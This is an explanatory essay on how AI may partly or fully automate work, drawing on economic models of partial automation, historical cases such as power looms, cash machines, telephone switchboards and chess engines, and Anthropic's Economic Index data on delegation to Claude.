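The shares c and h can also change. Practice and better design might help people find more errors and spoil fewer correct answers. But better AI can make people worse at this. Kulveit and colleagues cite research by Bansal and co-authors, who found that a more accurate AI sometimes makes a less effective team, because its users find it harder to predict when it will be wrong. An AI that fails on every refund over $500 is easier to supervise than one that fails on one ticket in fifty for no obvious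 reason.

The worker can become useful again by checking fewer tickets. Suppose the AI with the 2% error rate can flag the ten tickets in every hundred where its confidence is lowest, and that these contain 1.5 of its two errors. A worker who checks only those ten corrects 0.75 errors and introduces 0.17. The net reduction in errors saves about $23, which is more than the $15 the checking costs. The firm would keep the person in the task, but for only a tenth of the hours that checking every ticket takes.

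## Why automating part of a task can be cheaper than automating all of it

Software can do most of a task while a worker does the rest, such as checking only the ten least certain tickets in every hundred. Firms might pass through this stage on the way to full automation, or they might stop there because the last part of the task costs too much to automate. Li and colleagues argue that stopping there is often the cheapest choice in the long run. Their figures support this if each firm builds its own AI, but much less if firms share one.

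### The rising price of accuracy

The three-way cost test took the AI's error rate as given, but in Li and colleagues' model the firm decides how much accuracy to buy. For example, a manufacturer that wants software to inspect its products can further train a general image-recognition model, choosing how much to spend on example images, computing and a larger model. Spending more reduces mistakes, but each further gain in accuracy costs more than the last. AI researchers use the term "scaling laws" for the regular patterns by which errors fall as data, computing and model size increase.

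Li and colleagues estimated the pattern by training an image-recognition model under 80 combinations of settings. They used the results to calculate how much of a person's work each of two systems of different sizes would save.

| Task | Smaller system | Larger system |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between 2 categories | 80% | 91% |
| Choosing among 500 categories | 35% | 75% |

The larger system was trained with four times as many images and about a hundred times as much computation, but on the simple task it saved only another 11% of the original work.

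To convert accuracy into labour, the model uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If all the possible answers are equally likely, entropy is the number of yes-or-no questions it takes to find the right one. Suppose a support worker sorts tickets among 16 departments. That takes four questions, because each one halves the options. If AI narrows the choice to two departments, one question remains, so the AI has done three-quarters of the work. The general formula is

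share of labour saved = (H_task − H_AI) ÷ (H_task − H_required)

where H_task is the uncertainty at the start, H_AI is what remains after the AI has done its part, and H_required is what remains when people do the task. People make mistakes too, so the AI can take over the whole task without being perfect. It only has to match them.

Li and colleagues defend this step with psychology experiments in which people took longer to choose when they faced more uncertainty. But a worker with a shortlist of two departments still has to read the ticket, and the radiologists in the X-ray experiment took slightly longer when they saw the AI's estimates. If automating part of a task saves less labour than the formula implies, firms have more reason to automate all of it or none.

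In the model, each unit of uncertainty that the AI removes saves the same amount in wages but costs more to remove than the last. The firm stops when removing the next unit would cost more than it saves. Here is an invented example of a manufacturer that pays its inspectors $1 million a year.

| Share of the work automated | Yearly cost of the AI | Total cost, one firm | Total cost per firm, ten firms sharing the AI |
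|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 50% | $100,000 | $600,000 | $510,000 |
| 80% | $250,000 | $450,000 | $225,000 |
| 90% | $400,000 | $500,000 | $140,000 |
| 100% | $1,100,000 | $1,100,000 | $110,000 |

If the manufacturer buys the AI alone, it should automate 80% of the work, because going to 90% would cost another $150,000 and save only $100,000 in wages. A firm a tenth of its size should not buy the AI at all. But if ten manufacturers of the original size share one system, the cheapest option is to automate everything.

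### What happens when firms share an AI system

Li and colleagues applied their model to 420 visual tasks in the US economy, such as screening luggage or identifying animals. They surveyed 3,778 people about how often workers make mistakes at these tasks. Li and colleagues call the respondents domain experts, but they were users of the survey site Prolific who said they were familiar with the occupation. An AI model, GPT-4o, then estimated how many separate judgments each task involves, and five researchers checked its answers.

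| Who uses each AI system | Pay saved by partial automation | Pay saved by full automation | Pay that still goes to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm | 8.4% | 2.4% | 89.2% |
| Every US firm with the same task | 3.8% | 95.8% | 0.4% |

(The percentages are shares of the pay for work that image-recognition software could do.)

If each firm builds its own system, firms could profitably save about 11% of this pay, mostly through partial automation. Only the largest firms would automate anything, because more than 99.99% of firms do too little of any one task for the savings to cover the cost of a system.

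Partial automation almost disappears when firms share. Sharing within narrow industries, rather than across the whole economy, is enough to raise the total to 96.7%. In the industries where partial automation is still the better choice in the model at that scale, the AI does 93% of the visual work on average. An inspector who used to spend eight hours a day looking at products would spend about half an hour.

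The single-firm result depends heavily on a fixed cost of about $3.5 million per system over five years. That figure comes from one IBM forecasting project that did not involve images. A firm that can rent a ready-made system avoids most of this cost. Li and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already sell their models by use, though they say services built for particular industries are mostly not available yet. The second row is probably the better guide for a support desk that can rent an AI agent.

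This estimate is still an upper bound, as Li and colleagues say. It assumes that one system suits every firm with the same task, but firms have different products, cameras and rules, and each would have to pay to adapt the shared system. Even with economy-wide sharing, image recognition would take over work that accounts for less than 4% of all US pay.

### More cancers found with fewer readings

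A randomised trial in Sweden tested partial automation of a visual task, breast screening, on about 106,000 women. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Sweden, and half the women had theirs read this way. For the other half, an AI system scored each mammogram for risk, sent most of them to one radiologist and sent the riskiest to two. The radiologists could see the AI's score.

Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, while two radiologists without it detected 73.8%, and AI screening produced no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, though the difference was not statistically significant. Interim results had already shown that AI cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

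This augments the radiologist who still reads the mammogram and automates most second readings. If standard screening takes two readings per woman, a 44% cut leaves about 1.1. Cheaper readings are unlikely to create much extra demand, because screening programmes invite women by age. The hospital will therefore need fewer hours of reading, although radiologists have plenty of other work.

The trial provides good evidence that most mammograms do not need a second radiologist. It had no group in which AI read the mammograms alone, so it did not test whether they need a radiologist at all. A trial that let AI clear the lowest-risk mammograms by itself would better test whether the remaining radiologist will still be needed.

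### When one bad step spoils the whole task

Li and colleagues assume that AI's work can replace a person's, hour for hour. In another group of models, people are in a stronger position because the steps of a task depend on one another. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* traces the idea to the economist Michael Kremer, whose 1993 O-ring theory is named after the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. These models calculate the quality of the result by multiplying together the quality of each step. If a task has 20 steps and each goes right 99% of the time, the whole task goes right 82% of the time. At 95% per step, it goes right 36% of the time.

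Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply this to a worker with a fixed amount of time. When a machine takes over one step, the worker can spend longer on the others and do them better. Through this effect, which they call the "focus" mechanism, automating part of a job can raise the worker's income.

Suppose handling a complicated complaint is worth $100 to a firm if every step goes perfectly. The steps are finding the facts, choosing a remedy and negotiating with the customer. A worker has 30 minutes per complaint and can do a step at 80% quality in 10 minutes, 90% in 15 or 96% in 30. A machine does each of the first two steps at 95% quality but negotiates at only 50% quality.

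| Steps the machine does | Worker's time on each remaining step | Value of the result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 minutes | $51 |
| Facts | 15 minutes | $77 |
| Facts and remedy | 30 minutes | $87 |
| All three | – | $45 |

With the first two steps automated, having a person negotiate adds about $42 to the value of each complaint. The same improvement in the negotiation would add only $29 if those steps were still at 80% quality, so better machines have made the person's remaining step more valuable.

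The focus mechanism assumes that workers keep the same hours, but the firm may instead need fewer workers. At $30 an hour, cutting the negotiation from 30 minutes to 15 saves $7.50 and lowers the value of the result by about $5.40. The firm would make the cut, and if the number of complaints stayed the same, it would need half as many workers. Gans allows for this possibility in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, where a lawyer whose routine work disappears may have more time for strategy, or there may be less work for lawyers.

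When steps depend on one another, firms may also adopt automation in sudden jumps. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, this happens because the gain from automating one step depends on whether the AI can also do adjacent steps before a person checks the result. Suppose each step takes a person 10 minutes, and checking the AI's work takes 12 minutes however many steps it has done. Automating one step adds two minutes, but automating two steps in a row saves eight. A firm may therefore seem uninterested in AI for years and then automate several steps at once.

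### When a machine can do the last step

The complaint worker's strong position depends on the machine being bad at negotiating. If the machine improves to 95% on that step too, it can produce a result worth $86 without a person. Having a person spend half an hour negotiating would add 90 cents to that value and cost $15.

The firm would drop the person well before that. If the machine costs nothing to run, using it for all three steps is cheaper once its negotiating quality passes about 82%, even though a person reaches 90% in 15 minutes. Until then, the worker would notice no change as the machine gets better at negotiating.

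*Automation, Partial and Full* (Growiec, 2021) describes the same reversal for a whole economy. As long as some steps of a complex task still need people, automating the others raises the demand for human work. Once machines can do every step, people and machines become substitutes, and workers' share of output starts to fall. Evidence that AI is making workers more valuable therefore does not rule out a later collapse in their value.

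Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, examine how much the remaining human steps, which they call weak links, could hold back economic growth. The key number in their model is σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is below 1, every task is essential, and unlimited amounts of some tasks still leave output limited by the rest. If machines became infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of all costs, output would be multiplied by

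(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Jones and Tonetti suppose that machines do this for all cognitive work, which they put at a third of the economy. With their preferred σ of 0.3, output rises by less than a fifth. With a σ of 0.5 it rises by half, and with 0.75 it more than triples. The result therefore depends heavily on σ, which nobody can measure directly.

The paper's evidence for a low σ includes the falling share of US business income that goes to computers, which dropped from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% even as computing power grew enormously. When σ is low and one input becomes much more abundant than the others, the others receive a larger share of income.

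In Jones and Tonetti's model, workers' share of income eventually approaches 100% if people permanently keep even a small fixed share of tasks, but falls to zero if machines take over every task. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, economic growth looks the same in both cases for about 75 years. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, the growth paths separate within a few decades. Under either assumption, the fact that people still do important tasks today is little evidence that they will keep doing them.

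Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth cannot speed up much until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) questions how long that would take. Jones and Tonetti assume that new ideas improve machines across all tasks, but companies have strong reasons to aim research at the bottlenecks. In the complaint example, a person who negotiates adds $42 per complaint, so a machine that negotiated equally well would be worth about the same. The more valuable the last human step becomes, the more a developer can earn by automating it. The essay also suggests treating AIs as digital workers whose numbers can grow, which would relieve the shortage of human labour that slows growth in the model.

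These arguments are weaker for steps that people want a person to do. Jones and Tonetti give running a kindergarten class and comforting a patient with dementia as examples of work that may stay human for decades. Much of the value of such work may come from human company.

### Cheaper accuracy and AI that checks AI

Li and colleagues say their conclusions should extend from image recognition to language models, because both become more accurate at a rising cost. That similarity may not be enough, because image classification has a fixed list of possible answers, while it is much harder to say how many yes-or-no questions remain in a half-written reply to an angry customer.

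When a firm rents a language model, the developer pays to train it once and every customer gets the improvement, so the firm doesn't pay for accuracy the way the economic model assumes. A new release could move a firm from automating 80% of a task to automating 95% without the firm spending anything on training. The rising cost of accuracy might still slow the developer down, but the developer can spread that cost over millions of users.

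In the inspection example, a tenfold fall in the cost of AI would have the same effect on one firm as sharing the system among ten. Li and colleagues assume that the price of computing falls by a factor of 1.22 a year, so a tenfold fall would take almost 12 years. But engineers' time is a large part of the AI costs they count, and coding agents may reduce that part faster than computing prices fall.

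Lower prices do not guarantee full automation. If removing the last inspector cost $50 million a year, a firm would still pay $5 million a year after a tenfold price drop, all to save a small part of a $1 million payroll. Firms can also misjudge how hard the last part of a task is to automate, and a few have brought people back after replacing them entirely.

In Li and colleagues' model, the work left to people includes checking, but AI may take over that too. Some agents at Anthropic already review other agents' output. In the earlier support-ticket example, the AI made errors on 8% of tickets, and a worker caught five of every eight errors for $1.50 a ticket. Suppose a second AI checks each draft first, for 10 cents.

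| Errors the second AI catches | Cost per ticket without the worker | Cost per ticket with the worker |
|---|---|---|
| None (no second AI) | $3.70 | $3.20 |
| One in eight | $3.40 | $3.15 |
| Three in eight | $2.60 | $2.85 |

In the last row, the firm would keep the second AI and drop the worker, even though the AI is much worse at finding errors. The AI only has to remove enough errors that finding the rest is no longer worth paying $1.50 a ticket.

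The table assumes that the worker still catches five in eight of the errors that get past the second AI. If those errors are the hardest to spot, that share could be too high, and the firm would drop the worker sooner. But two copies of the same model may miss the same errors. The second AI would then catch few errors, as in the middle row, and would miss some that a person would find easily.

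## How long earlier machines left people in the work

People shared tasks with machines long before AI, and some of these arrangements ended long enough ago that we can see why. Jobs in American weaving grew for about a century after the power loom was introduced. Chess players who teamed up with computers kept their advantage over computers playing alone for perhaps a decade or two.

### Weaving: a century of growth, then saturation

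A power loom wove the cloth, while the worker refilled the shuttles, tied broken threads and watched for faults. Bessen, quoted in Techdirt's *Luddites Are Almost Always Wrong*, says that machines in the nineteenth century eliminated 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, yet the number of textile jobs quadrupled.

Employment could grow because people bought far more cloth. Bessen reports that over the century, output per worker in the American cotton industry rose nearly thirtyfold, while consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold. Dividing the second figure by the first gives a little over three times as many workers, close to the quadrupling he reports.

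Bessen's model also explains why the growth stopped. People have many uses for cloth, some worth more to them than others, and they buy it for every use worth more than the price. Demand elasticity is then

elasticity = p × f(p) ÷ D(p)

where p is the price, D(p) is the amount people buy at that price, and f(p) is how much more they would buy for each dollar off. Suppose the possible uses are spread evenly in value between nothing and $10 a yard.

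| Price per yard | Share of possible uses people buy for | Elasticity | Effect of higher productivity on jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8 | 20% | 4 | More jobs |
| $5 | 50% | 1 | No change |
| $1 | 90% | 0.1 | Fewer jobs |

A price cut at $8 adds many new uses to the few that people already buy for, but at $1 hardly any uses are left to add. Bessen roughly estimates that the price elasticity of demand for actual cotton cloth was 2.13 in 1810 and 0.02 in 1995. With those elasticities, a 10% rise in productivity would have raised employment by about 11% in 1810 and cut it by about 9% in 1995.

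Weavers kept a part in making cloth for two centuries, but the number of production workers making cotton and synthetic cloth in the United States fell by about 95% between 1958 and 2011, from more than 300,000 to 16,000. Imports caused some of the loss, especially after the mid-1990s, but Bessen attributes most of it to technology and changing demand.

Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) report that in the early Industrial Revolution, several hundred thousand skilled, well-paid hand weavers lost their work within a few decades to a smaller number of power-loom workers, who earned less and worked in dangerous conditions. This is compatible with Bessen's account, because he counts jobs in an American industry and does not follow the hand weavers. The power loom automated the hand weavers' work, and a generation later better looms augmented the work of mill workers.

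### Cash machines and the second half of the story

Bank tellers are a popular example of workers who survived automation. According to Bessen's figures, reproduced by Econlife, the United States went from 60,000 cash machines in 1985 to 352,000 in 2002, while the number of tellers rose from 500,000 to 527,000. Each branch needed fewer tellers, which made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. Tellers spent more of their time on complicated transactions.

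The number of tellers grew by only 5% in 17 years, while total US employment grew by roughly a quarter. States and Congress were also relaxing limits on where banks could open branches, so cash machines probably explain only part of the growth in branches.

The growth then reversed. Richmond Fed (2025) reports that the number of branches peaked at over 90,000 in 2010 and has since fallen by about 20,000. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 520,500 teller jobs in 2014 and expected an 8% fall to about 480,000 by 2024, according to CUInsight. The bureau's figure for 2025 was 339,200, 35% below the 2014 count, and its forecast for 2035 is about 294,500, according to eSkill's *Bank teller hiring in 2026*. Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* reports that job postings for tellers have also dropped by almost two-thirds.

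Online and mobile banking are the most likely cause. A cash machine took over one of the teller's tasks and made the branch cheaper to run, but a phone lets customers deposit a cheque or move money without visiting a branch. That removed most of the reasons for having a teller nearby, even if the phone wasn't good at the complicated transactions that tellers had kept.

A support desk could lose work in a similar way. If customers' own AI agents solve most problems before anyone contacts the company, its support workers will have fewer tickets, however well their AI assistant helps them.

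### Telephone switchboards: slow across the country, sudden in each city

Telephone operators once connected every call by plugging wires into a switchboard. Inventors had a machine for this by 1889, but AT&T, which dominated the American telephone system, installed its first dial telephones only in 1919 and replaced its last manual exchange in 1978.

For the first part of that period, operators were still cheaper and better than the machine, as AT&T found in experiments that began in 1902. But *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) shows that cost per call was only part of the problem. AT&T had built its equipment, prices, accounting and billing around operators. To replace them in one exchange, it had to get regulatory approval, install new machinery, hand out dial telephones, and draw up new numbers and directories. The final switch took a few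 minutes, but the preparation usually took two or three years.

Automatic switching was also worth more in large markets. N subscribers have N × (N − 1) ÷ 2 possible connections, so 100 have 4,950 and 10,000 have about 50 million. Manual switching therefore became disproportionately difficult as a city grew, while a village could manage with a few operators for decades. In AT&T's network, 32% of telephones had dials by 1930 and 60% by 1940.

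Local decisions also affected when cities switched to dial. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, while Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, switched in 1939. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) used such differences to study what happened to workers. They compared 261 smaller cities that switched by 1940 with more than 2,500 that didn't.

After a city switched to automatic telephone exchanges, the number of women aged 16 to 25 working as operators immediately fell by 50% to 80%. The machines took over the entry-level work, while operators still handled long-distance calls, information and emergencies, which needed more experienced staff.

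Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees from a genealogy website to follow individual operators, because most women changed their names when they married and couldn't be traced through the usual census links. Ten years later, operators from cities that had switched were less likely to have a job than similar women elsewhere, and those who worked were more likely to be in lower-paying occupations. Older operators were especially likely to have left the workforce.

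High turnover should have reduced layoffs, but it mostly removes people who would have left anyway. Up to 40% of operators quit each year, so an exchange that stopped hiring permanent staff three years before the switch could have had only about a fifth of them remaining, roughly the share AT&T expected to need in large cities. The women who stayed were the most likely to have wanted a career as an operator, and they lost the most.

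Younger women did much better. Automation closed off an entry-level job that as many as 10% to 15% of some cohorts might otherwise have held, yet it did not lower the employment rate of later cohorts of young women. More became typists and secretaries, at similar wages, and some took lower-paid jobs such as serving food. Most of the growth in secretarial jobs came in industries that had not employed secretaries before, which Feigenbaum and Gross take as a sign of new work. The recovery was weaker in manufacturing cities and during the Great Depression, when employers had less need for these women's labor.

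### Why electric factories took forty years

Factory electrification is a better guide to when a technology's gains arrive than to whom it replaces. New York and London had generating stations by 1881, but electricity had done little for business efficiency by 1900, according to History News Network's summary of Paul David's 1990 paper "The Dynamo and the Computer". In 1900, electric motors provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories, according to David's figures, cited in *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*.

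In a steam-powered factory, one large engine drove every machine through belts and shafts. Owners stacked the floors around the engine and placed machines where the belts could reach them. Replacing the engine with one large electric motor changed little. The big gains came when each machine had its own motor, because owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) links the rapid growth in American manufacturing productivity after the First World War to factories built this way.

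A firm that gives its support workers an AI assistant and changes nothing else may resemble the factory with one large motor. If so, any disappointing early results would be weak evidence of what AI can do, as would the fact that the firm still employs everyone.

### How long a person could improve a chess computer

In chess, machines kept getting better at the part of the work that people had kept. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, world champion Garry Kasparov promoted "advanced chess", in which players consult a computer during the game. Later "freestyle" tournaments allowed almost any combination of humans and chess programs, known as engines.

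According to *The Rise and Fall*, a history of these teams, the people steered games towards openings that suited their engine and chose between engines when their recommendations differed. Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good process could beat both a powerful machine alone and a strong player who used a machine badly.

ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess* dates the end of any real contest between the best human and an engine to 2005. People working with an engine could therefore still add to its play after it had become the better player, though it is hard to say for how long.

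Much of the evidence that a person and a computer play better chess together than either does alone consists of people repeating the claim. In 2014, Optum was still citing experts who said so. ChessBase insisted that engines did not do all the work in correspondence chess, where players have days to think about a move, but it did so in an article promoting a database of games from 2018.

Grading the moves is a better method. Kenneth Regan's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* used Rybka 3, an engine released in 2008, to analyse games from freestyle tournaments and computer championships. However, the events had different time limits, and Rybka 3 is unreliable for grading the much stronger play that came later, so we cannot use this method to determine when the gain from human help disappeared.

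Recent results suggest that the human contribution has disappeared, at least at the top level of correspondence chess. A forum post in *ELO rating* lists 126 draws and no wins in the world championship that began in 2022. A qualifying event in 2024 had 136 draws and one win. The only visible human contribution there was the blunder that led to the win, a move that was not among the engine's top five suggestions.

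The draws show that no player could add enough to beat another, but they don't directly compare a team with an engine alone, because all these players had engines. Chess also limits what a person can add, since nobody can improve on perfect play and good play by both sides seems to lead to a draw. Resetting a password has a similar limit, but designing a product doesn't, so a person might add something there for longer.

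### Eighty years of inventions and jobs

The stories of weavers, tellers and operators are famous partly because they are striking, so they may not be typical. *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) covers most of the American labour market from 1940 to 2018 and uses the text of patents to separate inventions that augment an occupation from those that automate it.

A patent counts as augmenting an occupation if its text resembles the occupation's job titles, which indicate what the workers produce, and as automating it if the text resembles descriptions of the workers' tasks. For example, a patent for strengthening fingernails matches the title "Technician, fingernail", while one for an automatic mail-processing machine matches the tasks of mail handlers. Autor and his co-authors kept the closest 15% of matches and gave more weight to patents that other inventors cited often.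 A patent can augment one occupation and automate another, or do both to the same occupation.

Occupations more exposed to one kind of invention also tended to be more exposed to the other, with a correlation of 0.74 between 1980 and 2018. But the two kinds had opposite effects on employment. To get closer to cause and effect, the study predicted later patents from breakthroughs two decades earlier, which are less likely to be a response to current demand for an occupation.

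| Effect on an occupation's employment growth per decade | 1940–1980 | 1980–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% more augmenting patents | +0.5 points | +0.3 points |
| 10% more automating patents | −0.3 points | −0.5 points |

On these estimates, an occupation with 10% more of both kinds would have grown slightly faster before 1980 and slightly slower afterwards. This change is uncertain because the pre-1980 automation estimate is indistinguishable from zero and the margins of error overlap. Simpler correlations show the shift more clearly, but Autor and colleagues caution that their measures are too rough for a definite conclusion. The estimates also compare occupations within industries, so they can't show whether technology raised or lowered total employment.

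Augmenting inventions also led to new job titles, while automating ones did not. Autor and colleagues estimate that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had job titles that had appeared since 1940. The Census Bureau doesn't count the people with each title, so if 40 of an occupation's 100 titles were new, the researchers counted 40% of its workers as doing new work. A check against 1940 records suggests that new titles have fewer workers than this method implies, at least in their first decade, so 60% may be too high.

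This is good evidence that technology can create work for people, but weak evidence that AI assistants in particular do. The study's method would probably classify software that drafts replies to customers as automating, because it resembles a support worker's tasks. To count as augmenting, the software would have to resemble what the occupation produces, perhaps by making a new kind of support possible.

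### What decided how long people stayed

| Machine | What people kept | Demand | What ended or shrank the arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power loom | Mending threads and watching looms | Grew enormously, then levelled off | Each weaver made more cloth, but buyers wanted little more |
| Cash machine | Complicated transactions | Supported more branches until about 2010 | Customers no longer needed to visit a branch |
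| Telephone dial | Long-distance, information and emergency calls | Kept growing | Machines became worthwhile in one city after another |
| Chess engine | Choosing openings and comparing engines | Not a factor | Engines left no mistakes that people could correct |

The date of an invention is a poor predictor of when it will replace people. A telephone switching machine existed for 30 years before AT&T installed one, and for almost 90 before the last manual exchange closed. People stayed in the work longest where customers still wanted much more of the product, where the task was closely connected to the rest of the business, and where machines were slow to take over the remaining steps. As the tellers' case shows, customers may also find a way to do without the whole service, a risk that is hard to see from inside the firm.

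Complete automation of an occupation has been rare. Bessen looked at the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census and found only one, elevator operator, that had disappeared by 2010 mainly because of automation. But an occupation that lost nearly all its jobs would still count as surviving.

### Whether AI will follow the same pattern

AEI's *To Understand AI Adoption, Focus on the Interdependencies* applies the switchboard lesson to AI and argues that adoption depends on how the technology fits into the rest of the firm. An AI agent that issues refunds needs access to orders, payments and fraud checks, and someone has to decide who is responsible when it pays the wrong person. Better models don't solve these problems by themselves, although coding agents should make the software work cheaper.

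Feigenbaum and Gross also give reasons to think operators faced a harsher shock than most workers will face from AI. The dial only replaced labour, whereas AI has many uses, and operators lost their jobs more abruptly than most people whose occupations are at risk today. If local economies could adjust to that shock, they might adjust to AI too.

The main weakness of this argument is that the dial could only connect calls, so a young woman who would have become an operator could become a typist instead. When a support worker loses a job to AI, the same models may also do much of the work in similar office jobs. The dial also affected a small share of total employment, and the recovery was weaker where employers had less need for displaced workers.

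Speed could matter as much as breadth. Bessen argues that faster technical change creates jobs faster if demand is elastic and people remain necessary. However, it also saturates demand sooner. Productivity takes about 115 years to rise thirtyfold at 3% a year, roughly the growth rate in nineteenth-century cotton, but only 19 years at 20%. A weaver could spend a whole career in a growing trade, while a worker in a trade changing at the faster rate might see both the boom and the decline.

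Demand might not keep up, either. A lower price can raise sales only once customers have noticed it and found new uses for the product. If a support desk's productivity doubles in a year but its customers take five years to double their orders, the desk may cut staff and need them again later.

Bessen first presented his forecast in 2017 and limited it to the next ten or twenty years. He expected most automation to remain partial because, he wrote, AI "fails miserably" at many things people do. That reason is much weaker now that agents finish many programming tasks on their own. He also warned that demand would stop protecting jobs in any occupation that AI could take over completely.

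The creation of new work is the part of the historical pattern that is hardest to extend to AI. Solar panels created work for specialist electricians that no machine could do. AI may be able to do many new office tasks as soon as someone can describe them, in which case new products would create fewer new jobs for people.

New work comes from rising demand as well as from inventions. Autor and colleagues found that new job titles appeared faster where an ageing population or other demographic changes raised demand, including in nursing, food service and housekeeping. Much of this work requires someone to be physically present, so language models alone can't take it over. It is also often badly paid. Since 1980, Americans without a college education have found new work mainly in low-paid personal and health services, and less often in the middle-paid factory and office jobs that earlier generations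 moved into.

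## What firms are choosing

Companies now hand many whole tasks to AI, but few say they have laid off workers as a result. Far more say they are hiring fewer people than they would have without it. Much of the evidence, including the most detailed records of how people use AI, comes from companies that sell it.

### How Anthropic sorts conversations

For its Economic Index, Anthropic has Claude read anonymised samples of conversations and assign each conversation to one of five types, described in *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025).

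| Type | What the user does | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | Hands over a task and takes the result with little back-and-forth | Automation |
| Feedback loop | Hands over a task and sends comments as needed | Automation |
| Task iteration | Works on the task with Claude over several rounds | Augmentation |
| Learning | Asks for information or an explanation | Augmentation |
| Validation | Asks for feedback on their own work | Augmentation |

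The difference between feedback loops and task iteration is small. In one of Anthropic's examples of a feedback loop, a user asks Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual. If the user also suggested a better opening line, the conversation might count as augmentation.

In Anthropic's chat product, the two categories have stayed close to an even split.

| Sample | Augmentation | Automation | Directive conversations only |
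|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% | 27% |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% | 39% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% | 32% |
| February 2026 | 53% | – | – |

The first three rows come from *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026), and the last comes from the trade publication PPC Land. Automation overtook augmentation in August 2025, but augmentation was ahead again in November. Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues still think the underlying trend is towards automation, because its share was higher in November than at the start of the year.

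Changes of this size are hard to interpret. When the researchers had an older version of Claude sort the August conversations, it classified 45% as automation instead of 49%. Switching models therefore made as much difference as the drop between August and November.

Even if delegation has really risen, the effect on workers may depend on the cause. Appel and colleagues suggest that users may hand over more tasks because the models have improved, which puts people who do those tasks at greater risk. Or users may have learned to delegate well, in which case the workers who learn fastest could earn more.

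### Why business traffic looks automated

The 77% automation share for business use in the September 2025 report comes from a different channel, the API (application programming interface), which companies' own software uses to send requests to Claude. Automated use still dominated this channel in November 2025. PPC Land reports that the automated share fell sharply by February 2026, and attributes the fall to a shift in how workflows are classified. The 77% figure is therefore out of date and may also depend on the classification method.

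More importantly, API traffic would look automated regardless of how the company used the answers. A program typically sends an instruction and receives a result without any follow-up discussion, so most of its requests look like directives. Appel and colleagues attribute the high share to the "programmatic nature" of this traffic.

A support desk's software might ask Claude to draft a reply to each of 1,000 tickets a day, with workers reading every draft, rewriting some and sending the replies themselves. If the workers also hold 50 collaborative conversations a day in the chat product, Anthropic would record 1,000 automated requests and 50 augmented ones, an automation share of 95%, although a person still answers every customer. The records could also understate automation. If a manager spends an afternoon going back and forth with Claude to design a bot that will replace the whole desk,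 Anthropic would record one long augmented conversation.

Overall automation can also rise while the split in chat stays even, because work is moving between products. The March 2026 edition of the *Anthropic Economic Index report* found that coding was shifting from collaborative use in chat to more automated workflows in the API. If chat stayed at 50% automation and the API at 77%, but chat's share of all use fell from 80% to 40%, the overall automation share would rise from 55% to 66%.

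The main text of the June 2026 edition reports how much Claude decided for itself, scored from 1 to 5, rather than an overall split. Anthropic compared chat and Cowork, its agent for office work, with Claude Code, its coding agent, and found that autonomy was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code. About two-thirds of that gap came from people delegating more of the same kind of work. A typical conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds in chat or Cowork and one human prompt in Claude Code. Much of the gap remained when both products ran on the same model, so the design of the product seems to matter more than the model.

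The same report has some evidence that people stay involved in more valuable work. In conversations about tasks from highly paid occupations, Claude wrote 1.34 times as much per turn as in those from poorly paid ones, but users also took 1.53 times as many turns. Anthropic reads this as a sign of augmentation. The extra turns could instead reflect how much instruction harder tasks take and how much supervision the AI still needs.

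In the business data, the tasks that companies send to Claude most often tend to cost more than the rarer ones. Appel and colleagues found only weak signs that price affects use, which makes sense if the AI costs far less than the worker's time. They think a bigger obstacle is getting the right information to the model, since a firm may first have to gather and organise what is scattered across old systems or known only to employees.

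All these figures describe one company's customers. Coding made up 46% of API traffic in November 2025, far more than its share of the economy's work, so the figures are better evidence of how people use Claude than of how firms in general divide work between people and machines.

### Delegating a task and keeping a job

Anthropic linked a survey of about 9,700 Claude users to records of how they used it. Those who handed more over to Claude, as measured by their share of automated sessions, were more optimistic about their pay, job security and chances of finding a new job. They were also more likely to say that AI had made their skills more valuable.

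One explanation is that a worker who delegates one task can spend the time on another and keep the credit for both. Another is that AI enthusiasts delegate more. Anthropic found similar results after allowing for how long people had used Claude, but length of use is a weak measure of enthusiasm. The respondents were also unusual, since about 30% worked in computing, compared with 4% of American workers, and only 12% were women.

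Only 10% of respondents thought they were likely to lose their own job within a year, but over a third put the chance that a junior colleague would lose theirs above 60%. The survey did not include most of those junior colleagues. Employers' own accounts suggest that the greater risk is to people who haven't been hired yet.

### More output, fewer new hires

Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 American companies that use Claude, including law firms, manufacturers, hedge funds and trucking companies. About two-thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI. Only two described someone losing a job because AI had eliminated the position, according to *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026). Ten companies had hired more, mainly to introduce AI tools.

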